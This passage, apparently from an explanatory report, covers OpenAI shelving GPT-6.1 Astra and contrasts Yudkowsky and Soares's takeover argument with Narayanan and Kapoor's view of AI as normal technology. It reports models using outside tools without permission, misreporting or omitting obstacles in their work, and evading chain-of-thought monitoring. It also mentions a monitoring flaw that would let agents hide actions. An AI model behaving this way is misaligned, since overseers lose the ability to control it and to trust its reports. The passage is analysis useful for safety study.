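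OpenAI describes its decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as separate from the training pause. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had improved at finishing long tasks, but it sometimes used outside tools without permission and its accounts of what it had done were less reliable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits.

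This suggests that training may be the cause. If it rewards a model for finishing a task and rarely penalises it for exceeding its authority, persistence and overreach could grow together. OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests this, and Jain said the company still had to investigate. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, she also said OpenAI would reuse the same base model and reward the correct behaviour in further training. The plan will work only if further training can correct the fault, whatever its cause.

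OpenAI gave up an improvement and some revenue by shelving the model. The choice was fairly easy in one respect, because customers already had a working product in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives no cause for the earlier model's behaviour, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by December. The safety report for the new model, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had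 failed, so OpenAI seems to have judged the remaining problem acceptable, though not solved. Outsiders can't assess that judgement without comparable figures for GPT-6.1.

### Whether ignorance implies grave danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would regard all these responses as inadequate for the systems they expect companies to build next. The companion website to their book If Anyone Builds It compares current models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. The site praises a 2024 demonstration in which researchers at Transluce studied a small model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. They found active patterns linked to dates and Bible verses, suppressed them, and got the right answer. But a programmer could have corrected the same mistake in a five-line program without any research.

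Not understanding a system doesn't by itself make it dangerous. In the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the danger also depends on the system's goals and capability. Training strengthens whatever produces good behaviour during training, so a developer who can't read the result doesn't know which goals it has acquired. Those goals may lead to quite different behaviour in new circumstances. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, and people then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference from people, so a system much more capable than humanity would take control, and nobody would get a second attempt. They conclude that governments should stop companies from building such systems.

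Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can limit an agent's permissions to what its task requires, record its actions, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machinery that may fail. None of these measures requires knowing the model's goals. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by changing the model alone, because the same persuasive email may be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and businesses to have reasons to avoid systems they can't control.

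OpenAI's experience partly supports each side. Its ordinary safeguards had serious flaws, although it had strong reasons to build them well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. On the other hand, people detected the incidents, stopped the models and strengthened the barriers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's own tests found no way for agents to easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

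The disagreement is mostly about whether people could still correct a failure after it happened. They plainly could with the writing assistant and the loan model, so Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are the right response there even if nobody ever explains the faults. The same safeguards are weaker evidence of safety for agents that are good at finding flaws in software, because the barriers around those agents are software too. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that such agents will become capable enough to defeat every barrier at once, and they can't show this just by pointing out that nobody understands the agents. That lack of understanding does make the possibility harder to rule out, because a developer who can't read a model's goals can judge it only by its past behaviour.
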